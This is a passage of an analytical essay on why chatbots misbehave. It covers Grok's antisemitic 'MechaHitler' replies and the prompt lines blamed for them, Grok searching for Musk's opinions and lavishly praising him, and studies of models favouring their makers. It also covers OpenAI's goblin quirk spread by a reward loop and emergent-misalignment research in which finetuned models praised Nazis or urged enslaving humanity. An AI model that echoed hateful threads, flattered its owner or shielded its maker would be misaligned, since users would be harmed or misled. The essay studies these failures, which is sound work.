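| The media | Assume that subjective views from the media are biased | Don't blindly defer to mainstream authority or media |
| Other people's posts | Warnings about X posts and search results reportedly gone | Match the post's tone, reply like a human, be engaging, don't repeat what the post says |
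| When outsiders saw it | At the time, on GitHub | After the incident, in xAI's explanation |

Under the published line about political correctness, Grok was supposed to make politically incorrect claims only when it could support them. Nobody can substantiate the view that Hitler would be the best man to deal with a problem, so a model that followed this line carefully would not have expressed it. The older line sounds similar but has no such condition, and is only about whom Grok may offend, not whether its claims are true.

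The published line's later history suggests that it could not have caused the Hitler posts by itself. xAI deleted the line after Tuesday's posts, but a revised version was back by the time of the company's apology, requiring "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. *Don't Change My View* (2025) prints the prompt for Grok 4, which xAI launched on 9 July, and it includes the line too. People soon found faults in Grok 4, but they were narrower.

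The published prompt may still have caused the earlier, milder drift. If thezvi has the order right, Grok made its remarks about Democrats, and perhaps those about Jewish executives, before the older instructions went live late on Monday night. xAI's explanation covers only the 16 hours after that, so it leaves out the period when Grok came closest to following its published instructions.

xAI called the older instructions "deprecated", meaning that Grok was no longer supposed to use them. It hasn't said who wrote them or when. They described Grok as a "maximally based" AI, as Blaze Media's *Grok issues a formal apology* notes. "Based" is internet slang for saying what you think without caring who minds, and it is popular on the online right. The reactivation may well have been an accident, but somebody at xAI had once chosen those words.

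Willison found that the line about offending the politically correct does not appear in xAI's published prompt history. xAI had started publishing its prompts in May to win back trust, but less than two months later the published text omitted some of the bot's instructions. Willison attributes the gap to xAI updating the public copy by hand, and suggests that it automate the updates.

### From a hateful thread to a hateful reply

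xAI singled out three lines from the older instructions. One was the line about offending people. Another was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The last was an instruction to "reply to the post just like a human", be engaging, and not repeat information already in the post.

When someone tags @grok, the model receives its instructions, the posts in the thread, and sometimes search results from X and the web.

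Grok's instruction to reflect the tone of a post made the thread an example for its reply to follow. This leads to chatter about baseball under a baseball post, but under a racist post it gives Grok a racist example. xAI itself found that the instruction made Grok follow earlier posts in the thread instead of refusing to join in.

The rule against repetition probably made this worse. It was presumably meant to keep the bot from being dull, but if everyone in a thread is hinting at something about Jewish surnames, a reply that has to be engaging and add something new will tend to say it outright.

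The line about giving offence then removes the usual reason to hold back. Together with "maximally based", it also implies what kind of person is writing, and the model can predict what such a person would say about a Jewish surname.

Grok's replies also became part of the thread, so one lapse could lead to another, as with Sydney. CBS News reports that Grok wrote several times that it had wrongly identified "Cindy Steinberg", but then kept making antisemitic remarks about her, sometimes in the same conversation. Users also baited Grok, and one seems to have made it choose between the name MechaHitler and a less alarming one.

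An example with invented numbers shows how much the combination can matter. Suppose the odds of an extremist reply are normally 1 to 100,000, and three things each multiply those odds by 30: the instruction to match the tone, the instruction not to fear giving offence, and a thread that is already hateful. Any two raise the chance of an extremist reply to about 0.9 percent, but all three raise it to about 21 percent. An engineer who tested both instructions on fifty ordinary posts would probably see no extremist replies.

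xAI says it identified the three lines through "multiple ablations", according to Engadget. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and check whether the behaviour stops. In the example above, taking out either instruction cuts the rate from 21 percent to 0.9 percent, so each would look like the culprit. The method can show that a line was necessary, but not that it would have been enough without the others, or without this particular model.

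### The claim that the model was not at fault

xAI's explanation described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model that powers" the bot. This could mean only that nobody had changed the model that week and that the instructions set off the behaviour. Or it could mean that the model itself contributed nothing.

Reasonable evidence supports the narrower claim. The private version of Grok reportedly behaved normally while the public bot was praising Hitler, and xAI said the fault affected none of its other services. If the model itself had been at fault, the private chat should have behaved the same way, provided both ran on the same version.

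But xAI did not blame the instructions at first. On the Tuesday, it promised to "update the model where training could be improved". On the Wednesday, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", which sounds like a fault of character. The company mentioned the code update only at the end of the week. The earlier statements show that xAI once thought the training was a plausible cause, though its final explanation may still be right, since companies often learn more as they investigate.

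Outsiders had the same suspicion. Solomon Messing, who studies social media and politics at New York University, told Engadget that a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. The blogger thezvi was "very confident" that adding the same line would not have done this to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, though he doesn't report trying it. Both were talking about the published line, because xAI hadn't yet disclosed the older instructions. They were probably right that the published line wasn't enough, and xAI doesn't blame it either, but their doubts are weaker evidence about the instructions that xAI did blame.

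Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* reports that Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, suspected xAI of quietly putting Grok 4 behind the bot a few days before announcing it. During the episode, Grok had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and after Grok 4's launch people noticed that the new model tended to look up Musk's opinions. If Walls was right, the model had changed shortly before the trouble, and even the narrower claim would be in doubt. His suspicion remains a guess, because it rests on one strange answer that resembles Grok 4's later behavior.

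Read thinks a badly worded prompt and new training data probably both contributed. Musk asked for politically incorrect facts 17 days before the Hitler posts. That is too little time to train a new base model, but it could have been enough to adjust an existing one with a modest set of examples. xAI hasn't said whether it did this.

The broader claim that the model contributed nothing is very hard to believe. The instructions told Grok to match the tone of a post and not to worry about giving offence. None of them mentioned Jews or Hitler, so the model supplied that content. In the numerical example, a model whose odds of an extremist reply started at 1 to 100 million would give one only about 0.03 percent of the time under the same three pressures. Developers can try to lower those starting odds through post-training. Messing said he would have dealt with hate speech in post-training or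 added a separate program to catch it, and that relying on a system prompt would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape".

A CNN correspondent soon found that Grok 4 would still produce antisemitic abuse after xAI had deleted the older instructions. According to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment*, she asked the model to write in the tone of a white nationalist, and it warned readers to be careful around Jews. CNN repeated the test several times over several days, until Grok 4 stopped answering that way. Producing such abuse on request is milder than posting it unprompted under strangers' posts, but an ordinary user's request was enough.

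### Posts that nobody had prompted

xAI's explanation also depends on Grok having picked up its extremism from the users it was answering. Grok's account later called itself "an unwitting echo for extremist posts". The historian Angus Johnston objected that one of the offending posts had not come from anything in its thread. The Decoder likewise reports that observers saw antisemitic comments in threads with no clear prompting, and Engadget describes Nazi references that came unprompted in some cases.

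Text that readers can't see may explain these observations. People can put invisible instructions in messages to Grok, as thezvi points out, and the bot can draw on search results that don't appear in the thread. A screenshot of a polite thread therefore doesn't prove that the model received only polite text. CBS reported that users thought Grok was drawing on far-right troll accounts, which it may have found by searching.

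Still, if Johnston was right about even one post, "echo" is the wrong word for what Grok did. The instruction to match a post's tone cannot produce hatred in a thread that contains none. The instruction to be "maximally based" possibly could, since it sets a character regardless of what anyone else writes, but the link between that character and antisemitism would then have come from the model.

### The test that nobody has published

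A controlled test could settle much of this. Researchers would run the threads from 8 July through Grok with and without the older instructions, count the extremist replies, and repeat the test with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If all the models praised Hitler, xAI would have a good case that the instructions were to blame. If only Grok did, the fault would lie largely in how xAI had trained it.

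No such test of Grok or any other model seems to be public. xAI says it simulated the threads that had caused the trouble, but it ran that test to confirm a fix and hasn't released the results.

The New York Times came closest to repeating the July episode. Its reporters used Grok's API, which lets programmers send text to the model directly, to give it the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. They then asked it 41 political questions from a survey organization, The Decoder reports. This is a good way to isolate the effect of a prompt on Grok's opinions, but a survey question is very different from a thread full of people joking about Jewish surnames. Repeating the episode exactly would also require the model version that the bot ran on and whatever its searches returned that day.

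### What xAI asked for, and what it got

After the Hitler posts, xAI tried to fix Grok largely by adding instructions. On 12 July it added the line "You never parrot the crap from context". *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) records this as one of several prompt changes within a week. The new line is nearly the opposite of telling the bot to reflect the tone of a post, so xAI's engineers evidently took the copying seriously.

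Records of the episode also remained on the web, much as records of Sydney's did. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 has no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the internet and found the viral posts in which Grok had called itself MechaHitler. The company again responded by adjusting the prompt. xAI also instructed Grok 4 to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar" earlier posts by Grok that it finds in searches.

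Musk and xAI intended the direction of the July change, which made Grok's answers more distrustful of the media and more likely to offend. Musk had publicly complained that Grok deferred to the media and had asked for politically incorrect material, and xAI had then written much the same wishes into the published prompt.

There is no evidence that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler. The company switched off the bot, deleted posts and apologized. But it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and did not disable the bot until about 3:13 in the afternoon, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after xAI knew something was wrong.

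It is harder to say whether xAI had accepted the risk, because no one is known to have warned it about these particular lines. But the May episode had shown that one careless instruction could take over the bot's behavior, and xAI had then promised closer review. xAI says it tests the bot's system prompt against different kinds of X user before release, but the older instructions came in through a separate code update, and these tests evidently didn't catch them. Running a few dozen hateful threads through the finished bot after every update would have taken little work and would probably have revealed the problem before the public noticed it.

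The older instructions make Grok's praise of Hitler less mysterious. They told a bot that anyone on X could tag to be "maximally based", to match the tone of whatever it was answering and not to mind whom it offended. A sensible person who read those lines would have expected racist replies before long, though not the name MechaHitler. Someone who read only the published line about well-substantiated claims might conclude that a slight push can turn a chatbot into a Nazi, because the praise looks so out of proportion to that line.

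## Whether Grok's opinions follow its owner's

The instructions that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts were live for sixteen hours. If Musk has been steering Grok's politics, the effect should persist and also show in its ordinary answers. If he has tried and failed, that would support the fragility explanation, since even the owner couldn't control the chatbot's character.

### The same questions under successive prompts

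In September 2025, The New York Times published its test of xAI's successive system prompts, which used 41 questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* gives an example. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been "associated with more violent incidents".

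The overall movement was less one-sided. FlowingData (2025) quotes the Times's finding that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

Suppose 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, which is about the most even split that fits this description. If each answer had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 31 percent of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of a push to the right. The grouping by topic is better evidence that something systematic happened, because random changes would not move economic answers one way and social answers the other.

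According to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, Grok's answers grew more conservative from May onwards, with one interruption. Right after the Hitler posts, an update moved them clearly to the left, but xAI reversed this within days. On 8 July Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

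The Times also tested Grok's business version, which runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, so the public bot's slant in mid-2025 came largely from its prompt. "Neutral" is relative here, since most studies place ChatGPT and Gemini somewhat left of centre.

Training may explain why the social answers moved left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual training goals of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty carry assumptions that correlate with left-leaning principles. If so, telling Grok to distrust the media and think for itself could expose those assumptions instead of removing them.

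But xAI never told Grok to be conservative in its published prompts. It told Grok to suspect the media and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, which offers little guidance on abortion. A more direct prompt might have made Grok's answers conservative. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a study by Bućan and colleagues in which a persona in the system prompt determined a model's political answers, whichever model was used. xAI could hardly have used such a prompt while publishing its prompts and promising political neutrality. The Times's result may therefore show the limits of indirect instructions more than the limits of prompts in general.

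### Looking up the owner

In July 2025 the newly launched Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." The model's visible reasoning included a statement that it had no personal opinions. Grok then searched the web for Musk's stance, searched X for his posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and answered "Israel".

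The news agency AFP, in *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025), confirmed that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked about colonizing Mars. Other users saw it do the same for questions about abortion and immigration. Grok did not look up his views when asked for the best type of mango.

Willison found nothing about Musk in the system prompt or in the instructions for the search tool. The prompt included an instruction to look for sources on all sides of a controversial question, so searching for one man's posts went against it. Willison trusted the text partly because Grok readily repeated it and the prompt allowed Grok to do so when users asked. A hidden instruction is still possible, since xAI's public record had omitted some of the X bot's instructions that same week, but nobody has found one.

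Grok's response varied with small changes in wording, and even when the question stayed the same. When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok ignored the instruction to answer in one word and produced a long comparison of both sides. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". If xAI had wanted to spread Musk's views, behavior this inconsistent would have been an unreliable way to do it.

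On 15 July xAI gave an explanation close to Willison's guess. The company said that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion but that it was Grok 4, built by xAI, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. A new press officer might do the same if a reporter asked for "your" position.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) provides some independent support for this explanation. In its experiments, models preferred the company that belonged to whatever identity the researchers had just assigned to them, even when both the model and the company were fictional. Their preferences among chief executives shifted in the same way, although how well known each executive was also mattered. The experiments show that a model can favour its maker without being told to, but they don't explain why Grok searched for Musk's posts, because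 they measured preferences rather than searches.

xAI first added a note to the prompt saying that following its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". The note also promised a fix to the underlying model, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports. By 15 July the prompt said that answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A prompt could suppress the habit within days, but xAI evidently thought that its source was in the training.

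This case fits neither explanation well. The result favoured the owner, as the steering explanation would predict, but no one is known to have asked for it. Fragile training doesn't explain it well either, because users were asking plain questions and Grok's behaviour followed from a fairly sensible inference about who made it. Willison thought there was a good chance that the behaviour was unintended. Even so, users noticed it within two days, and xAI could have found it by asking a few opinion questions and reading the model's reasoning.

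### Praise for Musk in November

On 17 November 2025 xAI released Grok 4.1. Over the next three days the bot on X praised Musk extravagantly. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* lists claims that he was fitter than LeBron James, smarter than Einstein and "a better communist than Joseph Stalin". xAI deleted many of the posts, and Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me".

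His account is partly right. Questions such as whether Musk would be a better communist than Stalin were meant to provoke, and once the first answers spread, users competed to get sillier ones. But other questions did not lead Grok toward Musk. When one user asked for the single greatest person in modern history, Grok named him. VentureBeat (2025) reports that when users put Bill Gates or someone else into the same questions, Grok was often far more critical. These comparisons were informal, but they suggest that the questions exposed a preference Grok already had.

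xAI's own testing had detected a related change. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated the day of the release, reports how often each model went along with a wrong answer that the user had suggested. The rate was 7 percent for Grok 4, but 19 percent for Grok 4.1 when it reasoned before answering and 23 percent when it didn't. xAI wrote that it had trained the model to be less sycophantic and that the training worked. Both can be true if the rate would otherwise have been higher still.

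The test measures deference to the user, so it isn't direct evidence about Musk. A more compliant model would be easier to lead into absurdities, which supports Musk's account, but greater compliance wouldn't explain why Grok treated Gates differently.

The July fix did not address this problem either, because it covered only whether Grok adopted Musk's opinions, not its opinion of Musk. There is no evidence that anyone at xAI asked for the praise, which was ridiculous enough to embarrass him. More moderate praise might have gone unnoticed. Musk did not say whether training had given the model a favourable view of him, and xAI did not answer Engadget's questions.

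### Do models favour their makers?

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) looked for a subtler form of the same bias. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, with questions such as whether an article was correct and how it reflected on the chief executive. They used other models to score how favourable each answer was. They then estimated how much more favourably models answered about their own maker, allowing for differences in how bad the stories were and how positive each model was in general.

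A score of 1 would mean a model was entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to the rest. xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. Finke and Casper found no significant bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

One of the stories was a blog post about Grok's searches for Musk's views. When asked whether a user should act differently towards xAI because of it, Grok 4.3 replied that no changes were needed and called the habit a "transient reasoning quirk". Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favourable.

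The paper offers three possible causes, which can overlap. A company may have wanted the bias, it may have produced it by accident (for example, by training on its employees' writing), or the model may have developed a goal of protecting its maker. The results can't show which of them apply. Four companies' models share the bias, which suggests a common cause, such as the model's knowledge of its own identity. But that cause alone doesn't explain why the bias is four times as large at xAI as at OpenAI, or why it is absent at Google.

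At all four companies, the newest model was the least biased. Developers may be reducing the bias, or newer models may be better at recognizing when they are being tested.

Researchers had already found that models resemble their makers politically. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe prominent political figures in the six official UN languages. Models from different regions made different moral judgements, and American models differed among themselves on progressive values. But the same model also judged people differently in different languages, which presumably no owner ordered. A company can pass on its outlook through the text it collects and the answers its staff prefer, without anyone deciding to steer the model.

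### Grok beside other chatbots

Studies disagree on how Grok's politics compare with those of its competitors. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites some that place Grok among the left-leaning majority of models and another that finds it the only right-leaning model of eight. In a comparison of nine models, Grok expressed its ideology more than any other.

Grok stood out more clearly before Sweden's 2026 election. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 political propositions. Grok's positions correlated least with those of the other models, at 0.627 on average, compared with about 0.82 each for Claude and Gemini. On the proposal to repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored 1.92, close to two right-wing parties' score of 2, while the other models averaged 0.79. Grok also opposed a third legal gender, which the others supported, and was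 more favourable to deporting immigrants for minor offences.

On average, the other models supported both the third legal gender and the repeal, so some of the support in these scores may reflect a tendency to agree with propositions. That tendency would not explain why Grok differed from the rest.

Timoneda's study suggests that simpler tests disagree partly because Grok's answers depend on who is asking. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. A scripted user revealed a randomly chosen political identity through small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Grok 4.3 moved its answers towards conservative users' views but gave liberals centrist answers. It also accommodated climate sceptics more than the other systems did.

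The older Grok 3 had accommodated liberals on abortion too. Timoneda describes the newer version as more conservative, but also writes that the average position stayed the same between releases. Asking Grok survey questions as an anonymous user, as the Times did, could miss this kind of change.

There is also evidence from Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared its biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's in February 2026 and again five days after the November midterms. They used a classifier that estimates whether the author of each sentence supports conservatives or liberals. In February, 89 percent of Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, while Democratic biographies hardly differed on average. The November results were almost the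 same.

Voting records in Congress explained most of the difference between the parties. On both sites, politicians with more conservative votes had biographies that seemed more conservative. The effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia, so the most liberal politicians got more liberal biographies there. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that person's supporters, which would resemble how Grok adjusted to conservative users.

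Grokipedia also tilted to the right overall. According to the researchers' figures, a politician in the exact middle of the voting scale, which runs roughly from −1 (left) to 1 (right), got a more conservative biography than on Wikipedia. Only politicians at about −0.3 or below got a more liberal one.

They then looked for signs of Musk's personal preferences. His political action committee, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 Republicans. These candidates' biographies moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money, a difference that was not statistically significant. The classifier cannot distinguish an author who takes a conservative's side from one who describes conservative positions, and no one knows whether another company's model would write similar biographies. But if xAI had trained its model to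 help Musk's allies, these articles would have been an obvious place to see it.

### Contradictions and corrections

Grok has often disagreed with Musk in public. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Grok answered that he was not. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control" and that its criticism of Musk appears every day (quoted in eWeek, *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*, 2025). If Musk can't stop this, his control over Grok seems limited.

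Those who believe in steering can reply that Grok's answers changed after Musk complained about them. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to "fix that by morning". New England Public Media (2025) reports that the new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects. Grok also began to blame the left for political violence shortly after Musk complained in June about its answer on that subject.

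But the reply is based on a few corrections that became news. If Grok criticizes Musk daily, most of its criticism goes uncorrected. Musk could change an answer he had noticed, yet in 2025 the model kept producing new ones he disliked.

The 2026 results suggest that xAI has since changed more than individual answers. The July 2025 prompts had failed to move Grok to the right on social issues, but by 2026 it was to the right of its competitors on questions about gender and had stopped accommodating liberals on abortion. Further training is a likely reason, though the studies used different questions and cannot rule out new instructions.

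Grok's shift to the right is the most clearly intended outcome in any of these cases, because Musk had said publicly that Grok was too "woke" and that he was working on it. He got much of the change he wanted, but more slowly and less evenly than his promises of overnight fixes implied.

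## Traits that spread beyond what was trained

Musk wanted Grok to change in roughly the way it did, but nobody at OpenAI wanted its models to talk about goblins. From November 2025, the models mentioned goblins increasingly often, even in parts of ChatGPT where the company had done nothing to encourage it.

A fondness for goblins is a stylistic quirk, much milder than Sydney's threats or Grok's praise of Hitler. It is useful evidence because OpenAI traced the habit to a particular reward and published figures on how it spread.

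### How a reward for playfulness produced goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly saw ChatGPT's increased use of "goblin" and "gremlin" after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming and investigated again only when GPT-5.4 produced a bigger rise a few months later.

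The second investigation led to Nerdy, a personality ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt described a playful mentor and included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

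The prompt explained part of the difference, but OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without the creature words, this reward tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited. Goblin metaphors are playful, so each score may have looked reasonable by itself, but the reward favoured the same joke over and over.

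OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit also grew in answers without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. With invented numbers, if training raised goblin mentions from 100 to 300 per 10,000 answers with the prompt, it would also have raised them from 1 to about 3 per 10,000 without it. An increase that small is easy to miss, but further rounds of training can multiply it.

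OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain goblins.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in the practice answers it writes during reinforcement learning.
4. OpenAI reuses some practice answers as example answers for further training.
5. The model learns from those examples and mentions goblins more readily still.

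Reusing the answers matters because a reward has an effect only while the developer is applying it, whereas an example answer can stay in a dataset and train the next model. GPT-5.5 seems to have picked up the habit in this way. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its example answers contained many goblins and gremlins, and further searching turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

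GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked it to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, beginning "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures".

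This is good evidence for the fragility explanation. Someone chose to reward playfulness, but a sensible person who knew this would not have predicted that the model would mention goblins, especially to users who had never selected Nerdy. OpenAI could have caught the habit sooner by comparing how often each word appears in the output of an old model and a new one. That test doesn't require guessing which word to look for, but nobody was expecting this kind of problem.

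### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

Goblins are playful, so their link to the reward makes sense in hindsight. The link is much harder to see in a case Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful task.

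The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with programming, each answered with code that had a security hole. The users had not asked for the holes, and the answers did not warn about them. A Japanese press summary from Nature Asia, issued when *Nature* published the work in January 2026, gives the main figures. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original model. For example, when asked for its philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humanity. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) adds that such models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

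Even so, the model answered about four in five of those questions acceptably, and the researchers had picked questions likely to produce bad answers. But nothing in the training data was about Nazis or the enslavement of humanity.

OpenAI then tested how general the effect was in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on each kind of answer and tested the copies on 44 unrelated prompts.

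Models became misaligned after training on bad advice about any of the subjects, but not after training on good advice. When someone who needed money quickly asked a model trained on bad car advice for ideas, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for developers because reviewers are more likely to overlook subtle errors.

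Wang and colleagues got a similar result with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is only a number and conveys much less information than an example answer, so the researchers took this as a sign that training was bringing out something already in the model. The retrained o3-mini sometimes referred to itself in its written reasoning as a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy persona".

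These experiments used much worse data than a careful developer would. When Wang and colleagues mixed good answers with bad ones, mild misalignment appeared only once a quarter of the health answers or three-quarters of the code was bad. More realistic training also had weaker effects. A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive, but not broadly misaligned. Training on human-written text caused broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

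The effect is also hard to capture in a single percentage. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the reported rates depend on a small set of questions, which model judges the answers, and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. The usual tests can also count a loss of ability as misalignment. The researchers tested eight models with 13 training datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

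### Finding the character inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They identified the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the bad training, then turned each one up or down to see what changed.

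One feature controlled the misalignment most strongly. Turning it up made an ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the badly trained copies. The ordinary text that activated it most was mainly quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other features were related to sarcasm.

This suggests how training a model on bad car advice can lead it to recommend bank robbery. The training has to make wrong answers more likely, and one way to do so is to strengthen a character who would give them and would also recommend crime.

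In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such characters. In four openly available models, harmful training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. When the researchers turned up a single feature in a well-behaved model, as many as 62 percent of its answers became misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

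Not everyone accepts that training only strengthens a darker character. *Nature*'s English press release, also from Nature Asia, says it is still unclear how the bad behaviour spreads. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful training can also damage the model's ability to represent different characters. Part of the evidence is that models given harmful training used the middle of a rating scale less and the extremes more. If the argument is right, some behaviour that looks villainous may result from this damage.

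### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for a character trait without searching through millions of features. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the method. The researchers write five pairs of system prompts, one in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. They ask the model the same 20 questions under all ten prompts, which gives 200 answers, and average the activations over the words of each answer. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups:

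persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Both groups answer the same questions, so what they share, such as subject matter and grammar, mostly cancels out, and this should leave the trait.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average activation is (4, 5) for evil answers and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The persona vector is the difference, (3, 4). Adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes should make the answers more evil, and subtracting it should make them less so.

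Izawa and colleagues found that pushing too hard along a persona vector made the model's text incoherent. Its score on a standard knowledge test changed by no more than half a percentage point for nearly every trait, so a developer who checked only that score would miss the problem.

Developers can also use persona vectors to flag training data before they train on it. One way is to run each example answer through the model, measure how far its activations lie along the vector, and compare that with the score for the answer the model would have given by itself. The score is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the activations and the vector, divided by the vector's length. If the evil vector is (3, 4), its length is 5, and an example answer with activations of (2.5, 3) scores (3 × 2.5 + 4 × 3) / 5, or 3.9. If the model's own answer has activations of (1, 1.5), it scores 1.8. The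 example lies 2.1 further in the evil direction, so training on many like it would probably push the model that way.

Yang and colleagues used a similar check to look for training data linked to sycophancy. The check takes little compute compared with a training run, and it can pick out examples that look harmless to a reader. But a developer has to choose which traits to screen for, and a vector for evil would probably not have flagged the goblins.

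A short trial run can reveal more. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5 percent of the training answers were bad, although the model still scored 0 percent on their misalignment test. The rise could have been an early warning or a false alarm. Dubiński and colleagues' results favour an early warning, because models trained on a mixture with 5 percent insecure code misbehaved when a prompt resembled the code they had learned from.

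### A theory of small pushes

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is the theory that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters a base model can play. To predict what a model will learn from a training example with prompt x and answer y, a developer should ask, in their words, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" The theory predicts that the assistant will become more like that character.

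Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably careless or malicious, so training on such code makes the assistant more careless or malicious in general. The theory can also explain why a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century, when people used those names.

On this view, the effect of a small push depends mostly on how much it reveals about the speaker. Suppose a model initially considers a malicious speaker a thousand times less likely than an honest one, and each piece of insecure code is twice as likely to come from the malicious one. After five examples, the chance that the speaker is malicious is only about 3 percent. After ten it is about even, and after twenty the odds are about a thousand to one in favour of malice. Each example doubles the odds, but nearly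 all the change in probability comes between the fifth and the fifteenth.

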